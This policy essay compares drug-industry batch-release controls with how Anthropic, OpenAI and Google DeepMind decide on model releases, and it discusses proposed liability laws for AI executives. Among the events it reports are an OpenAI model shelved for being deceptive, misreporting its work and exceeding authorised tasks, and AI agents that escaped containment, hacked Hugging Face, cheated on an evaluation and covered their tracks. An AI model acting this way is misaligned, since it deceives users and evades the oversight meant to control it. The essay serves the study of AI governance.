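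Comparing the two systems by their raw rates of recalls or inspection findings would be misleading, partly because the same plants often supply both markets. Valsartan tablets made with Zhejiang Huahai's ingredient were recalled in both the US and the EU. Those recalls don't show whether a QP or a quality unit is the better gatekeeper, since both had approved the tablets.

Inspection statistics have a similar problem. Because of the mutual recognition agreement, European authorities may never inspect an American plant that exports half its output to Europe. If the plant fails an FDA inspection, the failure appears only in American statistics. Europe's record would look better even though its patients take the same tablets.

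The United States also publishes more. FDA posts detailed warning letters online, and companies' internal documents come out in court. European authorities publish notices when a plant fails to comply with GMP, but these are usually much shorter. Recalls are also an ambiguous measure, because a company that looks honestly for bad batches can recall more than one that doesn't. GSK recalled nothing over the mix-ups that Eckard reported, so on her account Cidra's record in 2002 would have looked better than that of a plant that had recalled products over similar mix-ups.

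A fairer comparison would follow single batches that an American plant splits between the two markets. The quality unit and the importer's QP judge the same tablets using much the same file, so a researcher could measure how often the QP refuses a batch that the quality unit has approved. That figure could still mislead, because a plant may send the batches it doubts least to the stricter customer. The refusals are recorded in the companies' own files, so the researcher would have to ask for them.

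The table sets out the three arrangements against the four questions from the first section.

| | Quality unit | Qualified Person | Executive liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse, and can anyone overrule them? | The unit can reject any batch. Nobody may openly overrule it, but its own senior managers can decline to act, as Eckard alleged at Cidra. | The QP. Nobody else may sign, but the company can ask another QP. | It gives nobody a power to refuse. It gives the executive a reason not to press for release. |
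| What happens to a person who refuses? | The manufacturing rules offer no protection. A whistleblower may receive a share of a settlement years later. | The company must report an unexpected replacement, but it can still dismiss the QP. | Nothing protects the reviewer directly, though a dismissal could count against the executive later. |
| What happens to a person who approves wrongly? | Mostly the company pays. The head of quality could face a *Park* charge. | Suspension, professional discipline and perhaps a negligence case. | Up to a year in prison for a first misdemeanor, but prosecutors charged no executive at Ranbaxy. |
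| Who outside the company would find out? | FDA inspectors, customers such as Johnson & Johnson, and whistleblowers. | Inspectors who read the register, and for imports a QP outside the plant. Neither found the NDMA in valsartan. | Nobody, until an inspector or insider has already uncovered the violation. |

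## Who can stop the release of an AI model

No law in the United States or the European Union yet requires anyone to approve a frontier model before its developer releases it. Developers decide for themselves who can block a release, and they describe these arrangements in safety frameworks that they write and can revise. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ noticeably in who makes the decision.

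### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives the decision on whether to release its Claude models to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. Internal experts draft a Risk Report on what the company's models could do, what safeguards exist and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. After colleagues criticise the draft, the chief executive and the RSO approve it and make the "ultimate determination" on any development or release that depends on it.

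The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose much the same danger. The policy doesn't specify who judges how heavily the case relies on that argument, so the two people who make the decision may be able to determine, through the reasoning they choose, whether they need anyone else's approval.

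The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. Since both must approve a release, it seems that either can block one. But the policy does not require the RSO to have any particular qualification or to be independent of research, and it does not prevent the company from replacing an RSO who refuses. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He understands the models far better than an outsider would, but he also helps direct the research that produces them, and as a founder he gains if they succeed.

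Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and must separately publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If a model is used only internally, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Staff can therefore be using the model for weeks before the analysis appears, whereas a drug company must complete the batch record before the batch leaves quarantine.

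### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can approve or reject the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

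OpenAI's leadership may openly overrule its safety reviewers, whereas a US plant manager may not overrule the quality unit. OpenAI's safety committee is a stronger check than those reviewers. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee could delay launches over safety concerns (Peters, *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*). Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, no longer sits on it. But the committee relies on briefings from company leaders, so it may miss a problem that they have played down.

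The advisory group is harder to assess from outside. The framework does not name its members, according to the 2025 article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The group also depends on other people's evaluations, as a quality unit depends on the laboratory. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in an incident database, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The summary does not show whether the evaluations got worse. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported the same month that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, so these roles may not last.

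### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, leaves the decision to a committee. According to Google (2026), the laboratory's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and an AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, complements the forum. The laboratory's *Responsibility & Safety* also describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, which evaluates projects against Google's AI principles and advises research and product teams.

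For the most dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A designated internal body must approve it before broad deployment, according to ConductAtlas' third-party summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. Since September 2025 the company has also required these reviews before large internal rollouts of models that reach certain capability levels, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. This matters because many of the risks arise before any customer sees a model. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, added a governance section that frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls thin, with limited external accountability.

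### Which is a quality unit and which a QP

Google's Launch Review forum is the closest to a quality unit, because it is a standing group that must approve a release. OpenAI's advisory group does similar work but can only advise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest to an EU Qualified Person, because one identifiable person must approve. But the officer shares the decision with the chief executive, whose pressure a Qualified Person is supposed to be able to withstand.

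The internal reviewers at frontier AI developers all lack the legal basis that a quality unit or an EU Qualified Person (QP) has. If a developer ignored its reviewers, the release would still be lawful, although the company might have broken a promise.

Anthropic offers its staff more protection than US drug rules offer a reviewer. Employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the RSO or to an executive who doesn't report to the RSO, and a board member can receive reports about the RSO. The company promises not to retaliate and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. These promises are useful to someone who reports a breach, but an RSO who simply judges a model too risky has no breach to report.

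A person who approves a dangerous model is unlikely to be penalized personally. European authorities can suspend a QP, but no authority can suspend an RSO or a member of an advisory group. The more likely penalties are commercial or reputational, and they fall mostly on the company.

Outsiders would learn of a bad decision mainly from the company or its staff. Anthropic must share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and commission a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. It must also arrange an external review if a report covers a "highly capable" model (one that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research) and the public version omits important information. The trust must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers cannot block a release, but their comments are public.

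Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish report drawing on other outlets, says that by 10 November Anthropic had changed the wording in its share filing from "may imminently meet" that threshold to "has met". If it has, whether an external review is compulsory now depends on how much the company redacts. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each judge a report significantly redacted, which is a better safeguard than leaving that judgment to the two who approved the report.

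### The pledge Anthropic dropped

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its whole policy with version 3.0 and dropped its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

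Anthropic's reason was that the risk depends on what every developer does. It argued that if a careful company paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It now promises to delay only in narrow circumstances. It will delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its risks are contained, Anthropic will also delay until it matches them. The company concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether either condition holds.

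The argument is a serious one. A drug manufacturer that rejects a doubtful batch loses money, but its competitors must obey the same rules, so it doesn't have to worry that its caution will let a worse company take over the market. Anthropic's pledge bound no other company, and Anthropic gave it up when keeping it looked likely to put the company at a real disadvantage.

Critics object more to the broken promise than to the reasoning behind it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the company closely, thanks Anthropic for announcing the change openly but argues that people had relied on the old commitments and that breaking them makes it harder to build trust between laboratories and governments. In a second post, he accepts that the new policy lets the chief executive, the board and others veto a major advance at certain points, but notes that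 the company can change the policy's contents at any time. The old pledge also left some room for judgement, because under the May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it had to reduce the interim risk to a level that it decided was acceptable.

The rewrite shows who controls the rules for releasing a model. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, whose consent is not required. The two people bound by the policy day to day can therefore propose loosening it, whereas a drug company would have to ask a regulator to widen the limits in its marketing authorisation.

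Even after losing the pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei announced the pause on 30 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees would move to projects such as alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend. Amodei wrote that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

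He called the delays costly, but Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company had been listed for only eleven days, and a single rise in the share price is weak evidence, but it does suggest that investors do not always punish caution. The pause seems to have depended more on Amodei's judgement than on any rule. Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and it is equally free to resume.

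### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did not always tell users accurately what it had done, and went beyond the tasks they had authorised without checking with them. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that the model sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might have been unsafe.

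This is a better result than most of the drug cases in the previous section. The day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models, OpenAI decided not to release the model. The model was also better than earlier ones at finishing demanding work without help, so it would probably have sold well. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

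It is less clear which part of OpenAI's system worked. The reports attribute the decision to the company and do not mention a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group or a vote by the board's committee. The group may have advised against release and leadership agreed, or leadership may have decided first. Outsiders could not tell the difference, but only the first case would show that reviewers can stop a launch that executives want.

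OpenAI also had less to lose than a company with a single product. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported that OpenAI had added two more GPT-6 models the week before and said others would follow soon. Techkoll's site covered the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the refusal. A drug company can likewise reject a batch more easily when the next one is almost ready.

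It is also unclear what standard GPT-6.1 failed to meet. OpenAI reportedly compared it with the previous model, which is a sensible way to notice a decline, but didn't announce a numerical limit. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and keeping it from giving up too easily when it meets an obstacle. Someone has to choose the balance, and without a published limit, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have made the same choice if a rival had just released a stronger model.

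### What laws and pledges add

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The act also bars retaliation against employees who assess or manage these risks when they report a serious danger.

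SB 53 gives a company's promises some legal force by requiring it to follow its own framework. The law would not have prevented Anthropic's rewrite, though, because a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic states in its policy that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published its own compliance framework in May, and describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current law. California may find it much harder to enforce a promise made only in a voluntary document.

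New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which gives outsiders an institution to complain to. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An annual audit can establish whether a company follows its procedures, as a plant inspection does, but several models may come out between two audits. California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state certify developers who applied, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries. This certificate would have resembled a QP's, except that a company could have sold its model without one.

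None of these measures creates a QP. SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover internal governance, but the company does not have to name a senior person who answers for each release. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, before the governor negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53. Signatories to the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models are expected to assign the monitoring of risk management to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. Section 211.22 never required that separation of drug makers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to match the code, has a section on who is responsible for managing risk.

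On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord resembles a consent decree, except that no judge enforces it. Scripps News reports that in November Amodei called for measures beyond those in the accord, including mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations.

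The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic had already promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who sees a test fail on the day it happens has a large advantage over an inspector who reads the file a year later. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement, and agreeing to admit evaluators does not commit it to follow their decisions, so they lack the veto that an outside expert has under a consent decree.

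### What does not carry over from medicines

An AI model has no agreed specification for anyone to certify it against, whereas a tablet has dose limits that stay the same even if the manufacturer finds them difficult to measure. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, and that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It reworded its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

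A drug manufacturer learns from hundreds of batches made the same way and can validate the process before relying on it. AI companies have no comparable run of batches, because each major model is closer to a new product made by a new process. Reviewers can compare successive versions, such as GPT-6 and GPT-6.1, but they can learn much less from a handful of versions than from a long production history.

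AI models are easier to test than drugs in some ways. Tests do not destroy a model, and every copy is the same, so there is no hidden sub-batch like the one that killed patients at Devonport. But people will use a model in a very large number of situations, which makes rare failures hard to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of a million. A company that tests 100,000 conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it, and would need to test about three million for a 95 percent chance. If customers then hold 50 million conversations a day, it will happen about 50 times a day. These figures hold only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use, and Anthropic's policy warns that its models may become able to detect and manipulate tests.

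The largest difference is timing. A single decision before sale can protect every patient from a bad batch of medicine, because the batch harms nobody while in quarantine, but an AI model can do harm before release. Israel National News reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A committee that met only to approve public releases could not have prevented that. Thieves might also steal a model that the company never intended to sell, and a company can keep using a model internally after refusing to release it. Jain said that OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company too, but described the bar for models shipped to users as "extremely high".

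Some frameworks also apply before release. OpenAI's requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches its highest capability threshold, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. Anthropic announced in November that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help research future ones. That is the closest AI equivalent to quarantine, but a drug batch stays in quarantine until someone approves it rather than for a fixed period.

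### What each drug-industry model would require

| | What an AI company would have to do | What is missing outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Quality unit | Let a safety department approve test plans in advance, see every result and reject a model before internal use as well as before release | A law that makes it illegal to go ahead without the department's approval |
| Qualified Person | Have one named, qualified person sign for each model and each major update, in a register | A recognised qualification, a standard to certify against, and a regulator who reads the register |
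| Executive liability | Keep records showing that executives funded the safety staff and acted on their warnings | A defined violation for which an executive could be liable |

To adopt a quality unit, OpenAI would have to turn the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations into decisions that leadership could not reverse. Google would need to change less, since its forum already approves releases, but it would have to guarantee that the forum was independent of the teams that build the models. The unit would also need a written limit on retesting, set before the first result, because a developer that adjusts a model, repeats a failed evaluation and reports only the pass is doing what Barr did with its tablets.

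Personal certification would mean significant changes at Anthropic. The RSO would sign alone, could not be the executive who directs the research, and would have to sign before staff began large-scale internal use. Because there is no agreed specification, the certificate could cover only whether the company had done the tests and installed the safeguards that its published framework requires. It would still be useful, because a false certificate would be easy to prove. But the signature would guarantee very little if the company could rewrite the framework just before signing, so any change to the framework would need a regulator's consent or at least a delay before it took effect.

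The companies' own documents would make it easy to prove that an executive had authority over a release, which the *Park* doctrine requires. Anthropic's policy, for example, explicitly assigns the final decision to its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. But prosecutors would have no violation to charge, because the law has no equivalent of "adulterated" for a model released after careless testing. A bill that makes AI executives criminally liable has to define that violation first.

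## Proposals to make AI executives personally liable

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Less than three months later, two senators announced a bill that, according to one of them, could send the heads of AI companies to prison. Other lawmakers, an investor, a campaign group and several scholars made related proposals around the same time. The proposals differ on whether to punish companies or individuals, and whether a careful company should have a defence.

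### Why hacking law may not reach the companies

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted intentionally and knew the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so there may be no person with the necessary intent. Leonard Bailey, who once headed a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands.

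Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the published reports on the attack would read like a criminal indictment if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He is probably right, and the difference between an AI agent and an employee matters legally. US courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee commits on the job and for the company's benefit, but Slabe (2026) points out in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that this rule requires a human with a guilty mind.

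According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a nonprofit has filed a civil suit against OpenAI under California's hacking law, and Florida's attorney general has filed one against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Florida wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. An order binding Altman would resemble a consent decree that names a drug company's managers, and would not be a criminal conviction.

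### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. As MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, describes it, the bill covers two groups:

- **Operators**, who run an AI agent, would come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
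- **Developers**, who build agents, would be criminally and civilly liable if they fail to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place when they "knew, or had reason to know" that the agent was capable of it.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop either group. OpenAI would have been both operator and developer in the Hugging Face case, because it was running its own models.

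The wording for operators attaches recklessness to the AI agent, which has no legal state of mind. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* summarises a Washington Post article in which Hawley more sensibly described the target as users who deploy agents "in a reckless way", which is conduct a jury can judge.

The test for developers is easier for prosecutors to meet. A person has reason to know something if a reasonable person with the same facts would conclude it, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company did. They would also need to show only that the developer had reason to know what the agent could do, not that it would attack a particular victim. A developer that measures its models' hacking ability would find this hard to deny. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, argues that even under present law only the first company to have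 such an incident could claim it did not know.

The main dispute in most trials would therefore be what counts as a reasonable safeguard. A developer could argue that its rivals do no more, but that argument failed for Barr Laboratories.

It is less clear whether the bill covers executives. Murphy said it would force the heads of big AI companies "to develop responsibly or face prison time", so he evidently expects prosecutors to charge individuals, but Hawley wrote about making corporations and users liable. An executive who personally decided to run a dangerous agent might count as an operator. An executive who had the power to insist on better safeguards and didn't is the typical defendant under the *Park* doctrine, but the bill probably would not cover that person unless it defined "developer" to include managers.

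| | *Park* doctrine | AI Agent Accountability Act, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Shipping or holding an adulterated or misbranded product | Hacking damage or loss (operators); missing safeguards (developers) |
| Who can be guilty | Anyone whose position gave them the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation | Operators and developers of AI agents |
| State of mind | None, though some judges require negligence | Knowingly running the agent, plus recklessness (operators); knew, or had reason to know, what it could do (developers) |
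| Failure | Not preventing the violation, or not correcting it promptly | Not putting reasonable safeguards in place |
| Defence | The officer was powerless | The safeguards were reasonable |
| Prison | Up to one year for a first conviction | The hacking law's terms, which Hawley wants to increase |

The bill requires prosecutors to prove more than *Park* does and allows heavier punishment. Under current hacking law, someone who breaks into a computer and recklessly damages it can get up to five years in prison for a first offence if the losses reach $5,000 within a year. The bill's developer offence requires something close to negligence, so it resembles Judge Gruender's reading of *Park* in the DeCoster egg case more than the strict-liability reading.

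The bill had not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright published its analysis. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative commentary that opposes the bill, had already predicted that it would not advance this late in the session. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. They would still face opposition in Hawley's own party. His fellow Republicans mostly stressed the need to compete with China at the September hearing, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

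### Who else wants liability, and for whom

Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, said in a September video that anyone creating an AI that does illegal things "should either face liability or criminal sanction". He was replying, a few weeks before the November elections, to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive that he thought did not go far enough. In *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*, the Los Angeles Times took him to mean the companies. He was stating a position and did not say what the offence would be or who would commit it.

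Giorgos Tsetis wants individuals to be liable for AI. He co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and now invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI. In a Fortune commentary, *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) recalls that the law made him responsible if his supplements harmed anyone and that this kept him awake at night. US law treats supplements as a kind of food, so the *Park* doctrine applies to the people who run supplement companies. Tsetis says that personal liability made him worry about risks missing from the safety checklist and ensure that bad news reached him early.

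Liability could help or hurt him financially, because it might make the public trust the companies he has invested in, as he hopes, but might also slow them down. One founder's recollection is weak evidence of how executives in general respond. He asks for less than *Park* allows. He would punish leaders who release a system they know is seriously risky, underfund their safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings or hide problems, and he leaves open whether the penalty should be civil or criminal.

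Courts already convict individuals when prosecutors can prove intent. A Shanghai court sentenced the developers of the chat app Alien Chat for configuring it to bypass ethical safeguards, according to ComplexDiscovery.

Darryl Slabe proposes in Tech Policy Press a criminal offence for AI companies, modelled on a British offence of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a set threshold. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Using a system inside the company would count as deploying it. Slabe is a research fellow at ERA Cambridge who writes about AI liability. He led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences as a policy adviser in Australia, so he has a professional stake in this kind of law.

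Slabe cites *Dotterweich* and *Park* as evidence that American law can separate the act from the fault, so that a superior can be liable for failing to prevent an act by a subordinate or a machine. This is the closest anyone has come to applying the responsible corporate officer doctrine to AI developers, but Slabe uses it to support a corporate offence. The law firm Hogan Lovells also discusses the doctrine and AI, but only for executives at FDA-regulated companies who use AI in their work.

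The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, has published a model bill for state legislatures. In Tsalidis, in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, the developer of a frontier model is liable for catastrophic harm without any proof of fault. The harm must reach one of four levels:

- 100 deaths
- 500 people with serious injury or illness
- more than $1 billion in property damage
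- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid

Liability under the model bill is civil, so nobody would go to prison. The bill is usually described as applying to companies, but its definition of a developer includes any person who controls one "through day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. It excludes passive investors and individual board members who lack that authority. On a literal reading, a chief executive who decides on releases could personally owe the full damages. This is close to the *Park* test of responsibility and authority, although *Park* liability is criminal. Few individuals could pay a billion-dollar judgment, so damages beyond an executive's wealth would add no further deterrent.

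### The missing violation

In the *Park* case, Congress had already defined adulterated food, so the jury had to decide only whether Park was responsible for it, not whether the contaminated food had made anyone ill or whether Acme was well run. Several duties in AI law might serve the same purpose as that definition, but each has a weakness.

The closest existing candidate is the duty under California's SB 53 to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company can breach this duty without anyone being hurt, and the evidence would be in its own records. But the company writes the framework, and according to a July 2025 committee analysis reproduced by California Compute (2025), the bill prescribed no particular standards. The penalties are civil and fall on the company. If managers could go to prison for breaching the framework, their lawyers would make sure it committed the company to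 very little. Drug companies also write many of their own procedures, but the FDA can cite them for inadequate ones. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead use a similar document to limit liability. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, a developer that published and followed its safety protocol would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly.

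Violations of a duty to report incidents are easier to prove, and prosecutors charged the ExThera executive with breaking a similar duty. But such a duty covers only the concealment of an accident, not the carelessness that led to it. It may also miss important cases. Slabe cites two lawyers, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

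Other bills before Congress define violations more precisely. Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, which is on the Senate calendar (U.S. Senate, 2025), mainly covers age checks and disclosures for chatbots. According to his office, it would also impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. A transcript would often prove a violation, but the penalties cover only one kind of harm. A bipartisan bill that Semafor reported in July would require companies to be able to shut down their models at short notice. An inspector could ask for a demonstration, though Semafor notes that a clever model may try to resist being switched off.

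Another way to avoid writing a new list of violations is to treat an AI agent's actions as the company's own. A forum post titled *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes this for criminal as well as civil law, so the law would treat OpenAI as if OpenAI itself had hacked Hugging Face. If a crime requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would treat a company's AI somewhat like an employee and infer a guilty mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that a pattern may be hard to prove, and that under this rule the quality of the company's safeguards would not affect its guilt.

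According to Baker McKenzie (2026), companies in California can no longer defend themselves by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. This change helps hold a company liable only when it has broken some other rule.

A statute that worked like the drug law would have to define at least the following:

- an act that is illegal before anyone is hurt, such as running a model above a certain capability without specified tests and containment
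- who sets the standard, which should be someone other than the company
- whether the rule covers a company's internal use of its models, since that is where the Hugging Face attack began
- which managers are answerable, and what they must show to escape conviction

### A hypothetical case: the Hugging Face intrusion

Suppose that before July 2026 Congress had made it a misdemeanour to run a model with reduced safeguards on any system from which the model could reach computers outside the company. No such law existed, so nobody at OpenAI could have broken it, but this example shows how the *Park* test would work once an offence had been defined.

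According to Slabe, the agents escaped while OpenAI was evaluating them internally with reduced safeguards. They hacked Hugging Face and at least one other company, and were trying to cheat on the evaluation and cover their tracks. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), citing an investigation by the nonprofit METR, reports that more than 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 carried out the attack.

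The violation would be easy to prove because it would have occurred as soon as the agents had a way out, even if they had never used it. Similarly, a tablet made without proper controls is adulterated even if no one takes it.

Prosecutors would then have to show that a particular person had the responsibility and authority to prevent it, for example by ordering a sealed network, keeping the safeguards on or cancelling the test. The head of the team that ran the evaluation would almost certainly qualify. A chief executive could argue that nobody at the top of a large AI company can supervise every experiment. The Supreme Court gave some weight to that kind of argument for Acme's 874 shops but much less for its 16 warehouses. Tests of the most capable models with reduced safeguards are probably few enough to resemble the warehouses.

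OpenAI has said it did not know about the intrusion when it happened. Ignorance would not be a defence under *Park*, so the defendants would have to argue that they were powerless to prevent the intrusion. On the strict reading they would probably lose, because OpenAI could have used a properly sealed system or postponed the test.

On Gruender's reading, prosecutors would also have to prove negligence, and the evidence for that is mixed. After the attack, Anthropic reviewed its own evaluations and found three earlier intrusions that nobody had noticed. They came from environments that staff had wrongly believed were sealed. An OpenAI executive could cite this to argue that another careful company had made the same mistake. A prosecutor could reply that Anthropic found the problem as soon as it looked.

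The outcome might be different if agents escaped again in a later test, because the July attack would count against an AI executive as the FDA's 1970 letter counted against John Park. Under the FDA's criteria, which give weight to serious harm and ignored warnings, the second escape would be a much stronger case for prosecution than the first.

The proposals would produce different results on the same facts. Under the Hawley and Murphy bill, OpenAI could hardly deny having reason to know that its agents could hack, because the test measured that ability. It would therefore have to defend its safeguards. Under Slabe's offence, a court would also examine OpenAI's precautions if the damage passed the threshold. The Future of Life Institute's bill would not apply, because the attack was far from catastrophic.

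### The case against personal liability

Executives might respond to personal liability by learning less about risks. Ranbaxy's leaders ordered the destruction of a presentation about falsified data, and an AI executive could make sure that no such presentation is written. The phrase "had reason to know" reduces the benefit of ignorance but does not remove it, because a developer that runs fewer tests for dangerous abilities leaves prosecutors less evidence that it should have known about them. The best remedy is to make the tests compulsory, so that failing to run them is itself a violation. A bill by Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy set up a testing programme for advanced AI, which might provide a starting point.

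Liability could also fall on safety staff. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must approve releases and would therefore fit the *Park* test, while members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, who can only make recommendations, could say they were powerless. A law copied from *Park* would give safety staff a reason to prefer an advisory role to a veto, although a quality unit needs its veto to be useful. Lawmakers could excuse reviewers who had recorded an objection, or limit liability to the people who control the safety budget and the release date. The Future of Life Institute's definition might add to the problem, because it includes managers with authority over evaluation.

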